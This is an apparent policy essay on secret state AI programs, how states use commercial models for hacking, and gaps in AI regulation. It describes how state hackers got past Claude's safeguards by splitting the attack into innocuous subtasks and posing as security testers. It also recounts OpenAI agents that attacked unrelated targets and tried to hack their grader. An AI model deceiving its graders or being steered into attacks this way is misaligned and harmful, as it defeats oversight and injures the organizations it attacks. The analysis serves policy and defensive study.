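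Models also have different strengths. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building web pages and other software interfaces when it was released in July (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). But in a test of exploit development, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based on that one 41-task test.

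AISI's broader comparison is more favorable to China. On 70 tests of specific hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that AISI found an overall gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but a somewhat longer gap for multi-step attacks.

Tests that developers can't see in advance tend to show larger gaps between Chinese and American models. DeepSeek presented its V4 model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 Pro was closer to the older GPT-5 in CAISI's private tests, although it did nearly as well as the top American models in mathematics. Such tests are harder to prepare for, but CAISI is part of the US government,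 which has an interest in the result.

The smallest estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are given as percentages. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best models at 2.7% in April (The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026)), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These are differences in scores, and a small one can represent months of work if the best models already score near the top of the scale.

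All these estimates are probably too low for judging a secret Chinese model, because they leave out the American labs' unreleased models.

### Borrowing, copying and stealing

The Chinese state can use foreign models instead of building better ones at home, as its hackers did when they ran an espionage campaign with Claude. It can also download American open-weight models. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the military laboratory's request was probably the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on the output of its own R1.

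Chinese companies have allegedly distilled closed American models as well. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude through millions of exchanges from thousands of accounts. A White House adviser later made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking scores support the accusation. That would make sense if Claude refused to demonstrate the most dangerous skills, since a model can't copy answers it never sees. Companies can train on Claude's answers without a spy agency's help, so distillation gives a state program no particular advantage over them.

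The easiest way for the Chinese state to get well ahead of DeepSeek or Moonshot is to steal the weights of an American lab's model, though this would not put it ahead of the American lab. Suppose the lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and the Ministry of State Security steals the weights on the day the model is finished. If Chinese companies need seven months after the release to match the model, they will do so in November. Until then the ministry has a better model than any company in China, for a lead of up to ten months.

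## What state use of commercial models reveals about hidden capability

The espionage campaign that Chinese hackers ran with Claude in 2025 is weak evidence that China had no better model of its own, because a state could have several other reasons to use a company's model. Some other cases are much stronger evidence. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on who the users are and what they gave up to use the model.

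### The 2025 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company noticed the operation in mid-September, then spent ten days tracing it and banning the accounts. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a widely used catalog of hacking groups and their techniques, more cautiously calls the link to China "likely". The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

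The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code. A person chose a target, and the scaffold split the attack into small jobs for copies of Claude, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password. Each job looked harmless on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its findings.

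Most of the group's other tools were free security programs, and the code it wrote mainly connected them to Claude. Nothing Anthropic described required a secret model or even an unusual exploit.

### Later reports

Government-backed hackers now use commercial models routinely. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) called language models "essential tools" for such hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that by May the hackers were using the models for more technical work. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known security flaws and check attack code. APT27, which Google links to China, used Gemini to help write software that probably manages a network for hiding the origin of attacks.

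In November, Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system compared widely used software before and after a security fix to identify the flaw, then wrote and launched an attack. It combined frontier models with models on computers that the hackers controlled. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

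Google mentioned a China-linked group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. SecurityWeek reported on a similar Chinese project that relied on AI programming tools. These groups seem to be developing their own scaffolds rather than their own general models.

The widest range of state users appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026:

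| Users | What they did with Claude | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Broke into Ukrainian and European organizations and rebuilt their malware whenever security software detected it | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard, an elite Russian group |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates | Searched for zero-days and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month | Unclear |
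| Recruiters of informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Profiled people and wrote messages to them in Syrian Arabic | Probably a contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) |
| Monitors of Chinese dissidents | Produced daily briefings for officials | Probably a contractor (medium confidence) |
| Chinese police and security staff | Tracked petitioners and overseas activists | A city police unit and a local state security bureau, among others |
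| A Chinese military researcher | Wrote software for jamming radar and suppressing air defenses | Ties to research institutions including the military's Academy of Military Sciences |

All of these users had access to Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more powerful Mythos. Their behavior is therefore evidence only about whether their state had something better than a widely available model. A state could have had that and still been well behind Anthropic's unreleased models.

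### Why a state might use a company's model

The simplest explanation for a state's use of a commercial model is that it has no better one, but there are at least four others. More than one can be true at once. For example, a contractor might choose Claude partly because it is cheap.

| Explanation | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The state has nothing better | Its best units also use commercial models, even against important targets, and work hard to regain access after a ban |
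| It is saving something better | Commercial models do the routine work, while a few very well-defended targets fall in ways that are hard to explain |
| The operators can't use the secret model | The users are contractors, students or junior officials, and elite units are missing |
| The service is cheaper or hides the user | Operators use stolen or resold accounts and do their most sensitive work elsewhere |
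| The use is a test | Operators repeat the same tasks with several models, often on practice networks, and have little interest in stolen data |

The 2025 campaign was probably not just a test, because the targets were real and Anthropic found signs that the group handed its access to victims' systems to other teams for further spying. The group may also have wanted to learn how much of an operation AI could do, but a state would want to know that whether or not it had a secret model.

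An agency with a superior model might save it for important targets, as the Equation Group did with its hard-drive tool, but it would have less reason to save a model than an exploit. Victims can copy an exploit, as the Chinese group Buckeye probably did, and a fix makes it much less useful. A model stays on the agency's own computers, and victims can't rebuild it from the commands it sends, so the agency can keep using it. The agency would therefore have good reason to save the best exploits it found, but not to leave the model idle. It might still hold the model back if unusually fast or ingenious attacks would reveal that it existed.

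Lack of access to secret models is a good explanation for why people in several of Anthropic's cases used commercial ones. One of the undergraduates was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company, and the recruiters in the Syrian operation were drafting brochures to sell surveillance systems to government offices. Contractors like these would probably be among the last people to get a secret model, and city police officers would not get one much sooner.

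The military researcher's use of Claude is harder to explain this way. The researcher also used another model on an internal network. Anthropic does not identify it, and it may have been an ordinary open-weight model. If it had been much better than Claude, the researcher would have had little reason to develop the software with an American company's product, especially after changing the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

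Using a commercial service can save an attacker money and help disguise who they are. Someone with a stolen access key pays nothing, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. An attack that uses Claude and free software also looks much like the work of criminals. Anthropic warns that a sophisticated attack no longer reliably indicates a sophisticated attacker.

But this disguise mainly fools the victim. In 2025, Anthropic could see which organizations the hackers were attacking, what methods they used and what they stole. The group could have avoided this by running a model on its own servers. Its choice of Claude suggests that the group itself had no private model as good or as convenient, although others in the Chinese state might have had one.

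Anthropic found that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly passed some customers' requests to its American model, Claude. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought that Moonshot's Kimi was analyzing surveillance footage of a particular person. Another was working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defense. Neither had chosen Claude, so their requests are evidence only that they were willing to use a Chinese company's model.

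### How much to change one's mind

If most of these explanations predict some use of commercial models, seeing that use should not change anyone's mind very much. The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of an observation if the state has a better secret model, divided by its probability if the state doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

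Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a secret model better than the commercial ones its people use. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. The probabilities in the following examples are illustrative.

In the first example, a contractor for the state uses a commercial model. The chance of seeing this might be 0.8 if there is a secret model and 0.9 if there isn't, since the contractor wouldn't have access to it anyway:

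0.25 × (0.8 / 0.9) ≈ 0.22

Odds of 0.22 correspond to a probability of 0.22 / 1.22, or about 18%. The observation has hardly changed anything.

In the second, an intelligence agency relies on an outside company's model even though this is politically costly, as the NSA did with Mythos. An agency with something better would usually avoid the trouble, so the chance might be only 0.2 with a secret model and 0.8 without one:

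0.25 × (0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.06

The belief falls to about 6%.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Observation | Probability with a secret model | Probability without one | Belief if it started at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor use | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4% | 18% | 47% |
| Costly reliance | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Costly reliance, less common without a secret model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2% | 8% | 25% |
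| Costly reliance, fairly common even with one | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| Costly reliance, nearly as common with one | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4% | 18% | 47% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting belief, which the evidence can't supply. The other important input is the probability that an agency would rely on an outside model despite having a better one. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.7 makes the second example almost as uninformative as the first. Lowering the corresponding probability for an agency without a secret model from 0.8 to 0.6 makes little difference.

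Compartmentalization is the main reason the important number could be high. Suppose that there is a secret model, and that the people who rely on the outside model have a probability *c* of not being allowed to know about it. If they don't know, they behave as if it didn't exist and rely on the outside model with a probability of 0.8. If they do know, they rely on it with a probability of only 0.05. The overall probability is

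0.8 × *c* + 0.05 × (1 − *c*)

The second example's figure of 0.2 therefore assumes that *c* is 20%. If *c* is 50%, the belief falls from 20% to about 12% instead of 6%, and if *c* is 90%, it falls only to 18%. People who disagree about what the NSA's use of Mythos shows may be disagreeing about how widely the agency would share a secret model among its own staff.

New reports are also not always independent evidence. If contractors never get secret models, a tenth case of contractor use adds almost nothing to the first. It would then be a mistake to apply the ratio from the first example ten times, which would reduce a 20% belief to about 7%.

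### What companies miss

Companies see only the use of their own services and catch only some of the misuse. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that more sophisticated hackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Operators can also use a company's model to build a system and then run the system without that model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a mass surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic couldn't switch it off by banning the consultant.

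Tips between companies help a little. Anthropic found a covert political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. But companies can only share tips about use that at least one of them has noticed.

A lack of reports that a state's elite hackers use American commercial models is weak evidence that they have a better secret one. Suppose such a unit would use a commercial model with a probability of 0.2 if it had a better secret model and 0.8 if it didn't. If companies detect and disclose one such case in ten, the chance of no report is 0.98 with a secret model and 0.92 without one. An analyst who initially put the chance of a secret model at 20% should then raise it to only 21%. If companies detected and disclosed nine cases in ten, the analyst should raise it to 42%.

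### The most informative observations

The best evidence would be an observation that is much more likely if one conclusion is true than if the other is. The table ranks six observations by how strongly they would favor either conclusion, again using illustrative probabilities and a starting belief of 20%.

| Observation | Probability with a secret model | Probability without one | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
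| An attack that no known model could perform | 0.05 | 0.005 | 71% |
| Distress in an elite unit when it loses a commercial model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Politically costly reliance on an outside model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Enough computing power to train a frontier model, with no known customer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 43% |
| Ordinary use of a commercial model by an elite unit | 0.4 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Use by a contractor | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18% |

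An attack beyond the abilities of any known model would be the most dramatic evidence of a secret state model, but also the hardest to recognize. Skilled people might have carried it out, perhaps with a lab's unreleased model or with a released model and an enormous budget. If the probability of mistaking one of these for a secret state model is 0.03 rather than 0.005, the updated probability of such a model is 29% rather than 71%. Testing the best available models on the same target would reduce the uncertainty.

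The company reports describe nothing close to this. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations it described depended on an entirely new technique, though it would not expect to find a state's secret model by looking at how people use Claude. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. But commercial models can now find flaws in large numbers, so the increase could have happened without a secret model.

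Distress at losing a model is easier to observe, at least in a country where officials talk to reporters. A unit that spends money or uses political influence to get a model back probably has no good substitute. Outsiders would have to judge foreign hackers by what they do after a ban. A group that slows down, or quickly opens new accounts with another company, probably depends on commercial models. If it continues at the same pace and no company can find it among its users, it may have switched to an open-weight model or to one of its own.

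A purchase of computing power suggests a hidden frontier program only if it is large enough to train a frontier model. The sixteen chips that a Chinese military laboratory requested are too few. A site the size of Colossus 2 with no identifiable customers would be far more suspicious, although a company might be hiding its plans from competitors.

Ordinary use by an elite unit is weaker evidence than distress because the unit sacrifices less, but it is much stronger than another contractor case. The best foreign example is the Russian-speaking spies whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. If Russia had a superior model for hacking, such a group would be one of the first to get it. Instead, the spies used Claude at every stage of their operations, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of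 gigabytes of stolen data, which exposed their work to an American company. They may still have used a better model for operations that nobody has discovered, and Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting on the group.

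## How a hidden state lead would weaken rules built around AI companies

Most rules for advanced AI rest on the assumption that a few well-known companies build the most capable models. If that is true, officials can test the models, warn the companies about dangers and, if necessary, get all of them to slow down. If a secret state program were ahead, the most capable model would belong to an organization that these rules don't cover. So far, there is better evidence for a lesser problem, in which agencies secretly adapt the companies' models.

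### Whom the rules cover

The frontier labs began with voluntary safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if it finds them. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised further checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

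Since January 2026, California's *SB 53* (2025), which covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish such frameworks. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar but allows only 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

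Neither California's law nor New York's would apply to a secret federal program. Both define a developer as a "person". New York's definition of that term ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert", which implies that government bodies don't count. California's definitions don't explicitly exclude them. Both laws also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. Even without this wording, a state generally can't regulate a federal agency's own operations, because the Constitution puts federal law above state law.

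The European Union's AI Act has a broader exclusion in Article 2, which exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a company runs them. The Act would apply if police later used such a system for ordinary law enforcement. Its separate duties for general-purpose models apply to organizations that put a model on the European market, which an agency with a secret model would not do.

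The most ambitious recent proposal also concerns companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports, companies would have to:

- assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally
- submit models to mandatory tests, after which the government could block their release or internal use
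- give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees
- wait before using a much stronger model to improve future ones
- keep to limits on how fast the whole industry advances.

These rules would cover unreleased models much better than current law does. Amodei argues that they must be compulsory because a single company that refused to follow them could put the public at risk. A government program with an equally capable model could pose the same risk, but the five principles would not bind it. Amodei also wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, but that freedom would not help with a federal program. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic.

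### How a hidden lead would defeat them

Suppose an American agency has secretly trained a model that is a year ahead of the labs' best. Nobody would have to publish a safety framework for it or let an outside auditor see it. A company that trained the model under contract would still be a frontier developer under California's law. Giving the model to an agency for use on missions would count as deployment, so the company would have to publish a report. But it could redact whatever national security required, and would have to explain the redactions only as far as secrecy allowed. Giving the model to an agency mainly for evaluation would not count as deployment.

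The hidden model would lead to mistakes about timing. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before a model's release as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders use the model to repair software before attackers have anything similar. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in July, the defenders appear to have six months. But if a hostile state has had an equally good model since the previous January, the defenders start a year late. Some tests of the labs' models would still be valid. For example, a test of whether a company's model can help someone make a biological weapon has the same result whether or not a better model exists elsewhere.

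Regulators could make a similar mistake. From 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the legal definition of a frontier model, and it would base its advice on the models it knew about.

A pause by the companies would lengthen the lead of a program that kept working. The pause delays the date on which the labs reach each new capability, but not the date on which the program does, so for those capabilities:

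new lead time = old lead time + length of the pause

If the companies stopped for six months, a secret state program that had been three months ahead would end up nine months ahead, and one that had been two months behind would end up four months ahead.

A waiting period would do less damage because the labs could continue their research with older models. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. In the earlier example, a lab finishes a model every six months, and each model makes research 1.3 times as fast as before. In two years, the lab does research that would take 48 months at the original speed. With a three-month wait before using each model, it would do about 43 months' worth. An otherwise identical state program that ignored the rule would then be about two months ahead. If new models kept arriving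 on the same schedule, its lead could never exceed the three-month wait.

These calculations apply only to a program that doesn't depend on the labs' models. The NSA's reliance on Mythos suggests that American agencies get their best general models from companies, so a pause would slow the agencies too. It would also leave foreign programs with fewer American advances to copy or steal.

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei wants export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centers and better protection of model weights to prevent China from catching up while American labs slow down. These measures would hinder a secret Chinese program even if nobody had found it, but they would not affect a secret American one.

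An international agreement would have trouble limiting hidden state programs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous AI development while keeping current, safe uses. Verifying a limit on training means finding the chips and checking how their owners use them. Inspectors can do this at a data center that a government has declared, but they might miss a secret site or a program that rents part of a commercial data center.

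A secret training method would be even harder to detect. Limits on computing are based on the assumption that training a dangerous model takes more than a certain amount of computing. If a state had a method that made its chips ten times as effective, it could train a more capable model at a declared site than the limit was meant to allow, without exceeding the limit.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would treat unauthorized development beyond its limits as aimed at superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of destroying humanity. This would avoid an argument about the violator's intentions, but somebody would first have to find the violation.

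Outsiders would also learn nothing from accidents in a secret program. Companies have disclosed several cases in which models under test broke into other organizations' systems. In the most serious, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. METR investigated, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. If an intelligence agency's AI agents did the same, other developers would not learn that their own systems might have the same fault. The victim might also think the attack was deliberate. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither government is likely to use it to report an accident in a program it has not acknowledged.

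### When agencies adapt a company's model

Rules built around AI companies already have a gap, even if no state has a secret lead. A lab tests a model with its usual safeguards and publishes the results. An agency can then obtain a version with fewer restrictions, train it on private exploits and connect it to hacking tools and secret files. The lab's tests do not show how this new system will behave.

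California's law requires a new report when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but it doesn't apply to an agency that modifies its own copy. Outside evaluators at the lab might not notice such changes, because their access would resemble an ordinary employee's, and ordinary employees can't see classified work.

The lab would also have little power to enforce its own limits. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. They may "develop AI technologies internally" if security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum also orders them to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

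If a lab needs permission to withdraw or change the government's copy of a model, soldiers are protected from a supplier that switches off a tool in the middle of an operation. But if the lab discovered a dangerous fault in the model, it would have to persuade the agency to act, perhaps without knowing how the agency had modified its copy.

This is a smaller problem than a hidden frontier model would be, because regulators would still know roughly how capable the best models are. They would know less about how reliable an adapted model was and what people were doing with it.

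### What rules bind the agencies

The Constitution and surveillance law apply to American agencies whatever software they use, and a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons. But the government has changed its main policy on AI for national security.

In October 2024, the White House issued its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* called it by far the most comprehensive statement of American policy on the subject. A framework issued with it banned some uses of AI, such as removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic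 Directive on AI* (2026) described NSM-25 as outdated and a burden on AI adoption.

NSPM-11 still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and prohibits unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for following the law. The memorandum ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons directive and a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, within 90 days. It also ordered a classified annex, so the public text may not contain all the rules.

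The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticized the memorandum for giving agencies little guidance on how to protect people's rights. The memorandum gives even less attention to accidents, defining "AI incident response" but never using the term again in its public text. It does not allow anyone to sue if an agency ignores it. An agency can grant itself a waiver of up to a year to keep using a company with a record of violating the policy, but it must report the waiver to two White House advisers. Breaking Defense noted that this provision allowed the NSA to keep using Mythos.

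Congress provides a check outside the executive branch. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders. These members can ask questions and cut off funding, but they may not have the technical knowledge to tell whether a secret model is safe to use or ahead of the labs' models. A briefing can also leave doubt, and accounts conflict about what Senator Warner heard about Mythos.

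Some members of Congress also want public hearings. After NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

Inspectors general can examine a program and read its classified files, as one eventually did with Trailblazer. But the defense secretary can block an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, and Congress must then be told. These checks work better for finding waste and lawbreaking than for finding the risk of a serious accident in a legal, well-run program.

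### Three arguments for secret state capability

A technically skilled agency can test companies' models better than one that depends on the companies for advice. Delaney and Acharya argue that no private company can match the government's expertise in defending against foreign states. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026) describes a bill that would rely on this expertise by requiring developers to let the NSA evaluate powerful models before release.

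The argument is good for testing, but a tester needs experts and access to the company's model, not a secret frontier model of its own. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It kept the EternalBlue flaw for its own use, and it might also want to exploit what it learned from a company's model. If the NSA were secretly ahead, mandatory review would let it see every competitor's model while nobody reviewed its own. CAISI has less of a conflict because it tests models but does no spying.

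Secrecy can also stop the spread of dangerous discoveries, such as the cryptographic attacks that the labs withheld in 2026. But this is a reason to hide the method, not to hide that a program exists or has had an accident. California's law already makes a similar distinction. A company may remove sensitive details from a published report, but it must keep the full version for five years and, where possible, explain what it removed.

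The last argument is that a state with a lead could check on its rivals more easily. A better model might find hidden data centers in satellite images or notice suspicious patterns in chip purchases. A lead would also make cheating less dangerous. If a country is six months ahead when an agreement stops progress, a rival that secretly keeps working needs about six months to catch up, so inspectors who usually discover cheating within three months would be fast enough.

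A hidden lead would help the country that holds it, but it could make an agreement harder to reach. A rival that suspected the lead would have good reason to keep working and to refuse inspections that might reveal how far behind it was. The leader could reassure the rival by opening the secret program to inspection, but that would end its secrecy. A lead therefore helps verification much more when both sides know about it.

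### Possible remedies

None of the main remedies would require an agency to publish its secrets, but they would uncover different things:

| Remedy | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from agencies | Accidents with secret or adapted models | A lead that has caused no accident |
| Cleared outside evaluators | Poor testing and unsafe modifications | Programs that nobody tells them about |
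| Disclosure based on capability | A general model as good as the labs' best | Narrow tools that the tests don't measure |
| Monitoring of computing | Large training runs | Adapted models and more efficient methods |

Incident reporting would be the easiest to introduce. Congress could require agencies to send classified reports to the intelligence committees and to a technical office that could warn the labs without naming the source. American rules on dangerous pathogens offer a precedent, since they cover government laboratories as well as private ones. But copying the state laws' definition of an incident would be a mistake. It mostly requires an injury, a catastrophe, or deception that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe, so it could miss an agent that broke into someone else's network and did little damage.

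Evaluators with security clearances would take longer to arrange but would depend less on an agency's willingness to admit mistakes. Amodei compares embedded evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. NSPM-11 calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government, which could supply people to do a similar job at the agencies. They would need clearances for the right compartments and a way to report to Congress if the agency ignored them. Otherwise the agency could keep them away from its most worrying program.

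Disclosure based on capability would address a hidden lead more directly. The America First Policy Institute notes that companies could avoid rules triggered by a planned release by claiming they did not intend to release a model. One of its proposals would have companies report regularly on their best unreleased models, including benchmark scores and the computing power they devote to running them. Congress could require the same reports from agencies, which never plan a public release. The NSA should not be the only judge of its own models, so an independent party would have to run or check the tests.

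Of the four, only monitoring of computing might find a program that its managers wanted to hide from their own overseers. NSPM-11 asks for a plan to build high-security AI computing facilities. Congress could fund these facilities only on the condition that they keep a classified record of every large training run, and it could require cloud companies to keep similar records for government customers. These records would not catch an agency that adapted a company's model with a few hundred chips. For the adapted models that agencies are already known to use, incident reports and cleared evaluators would help more.
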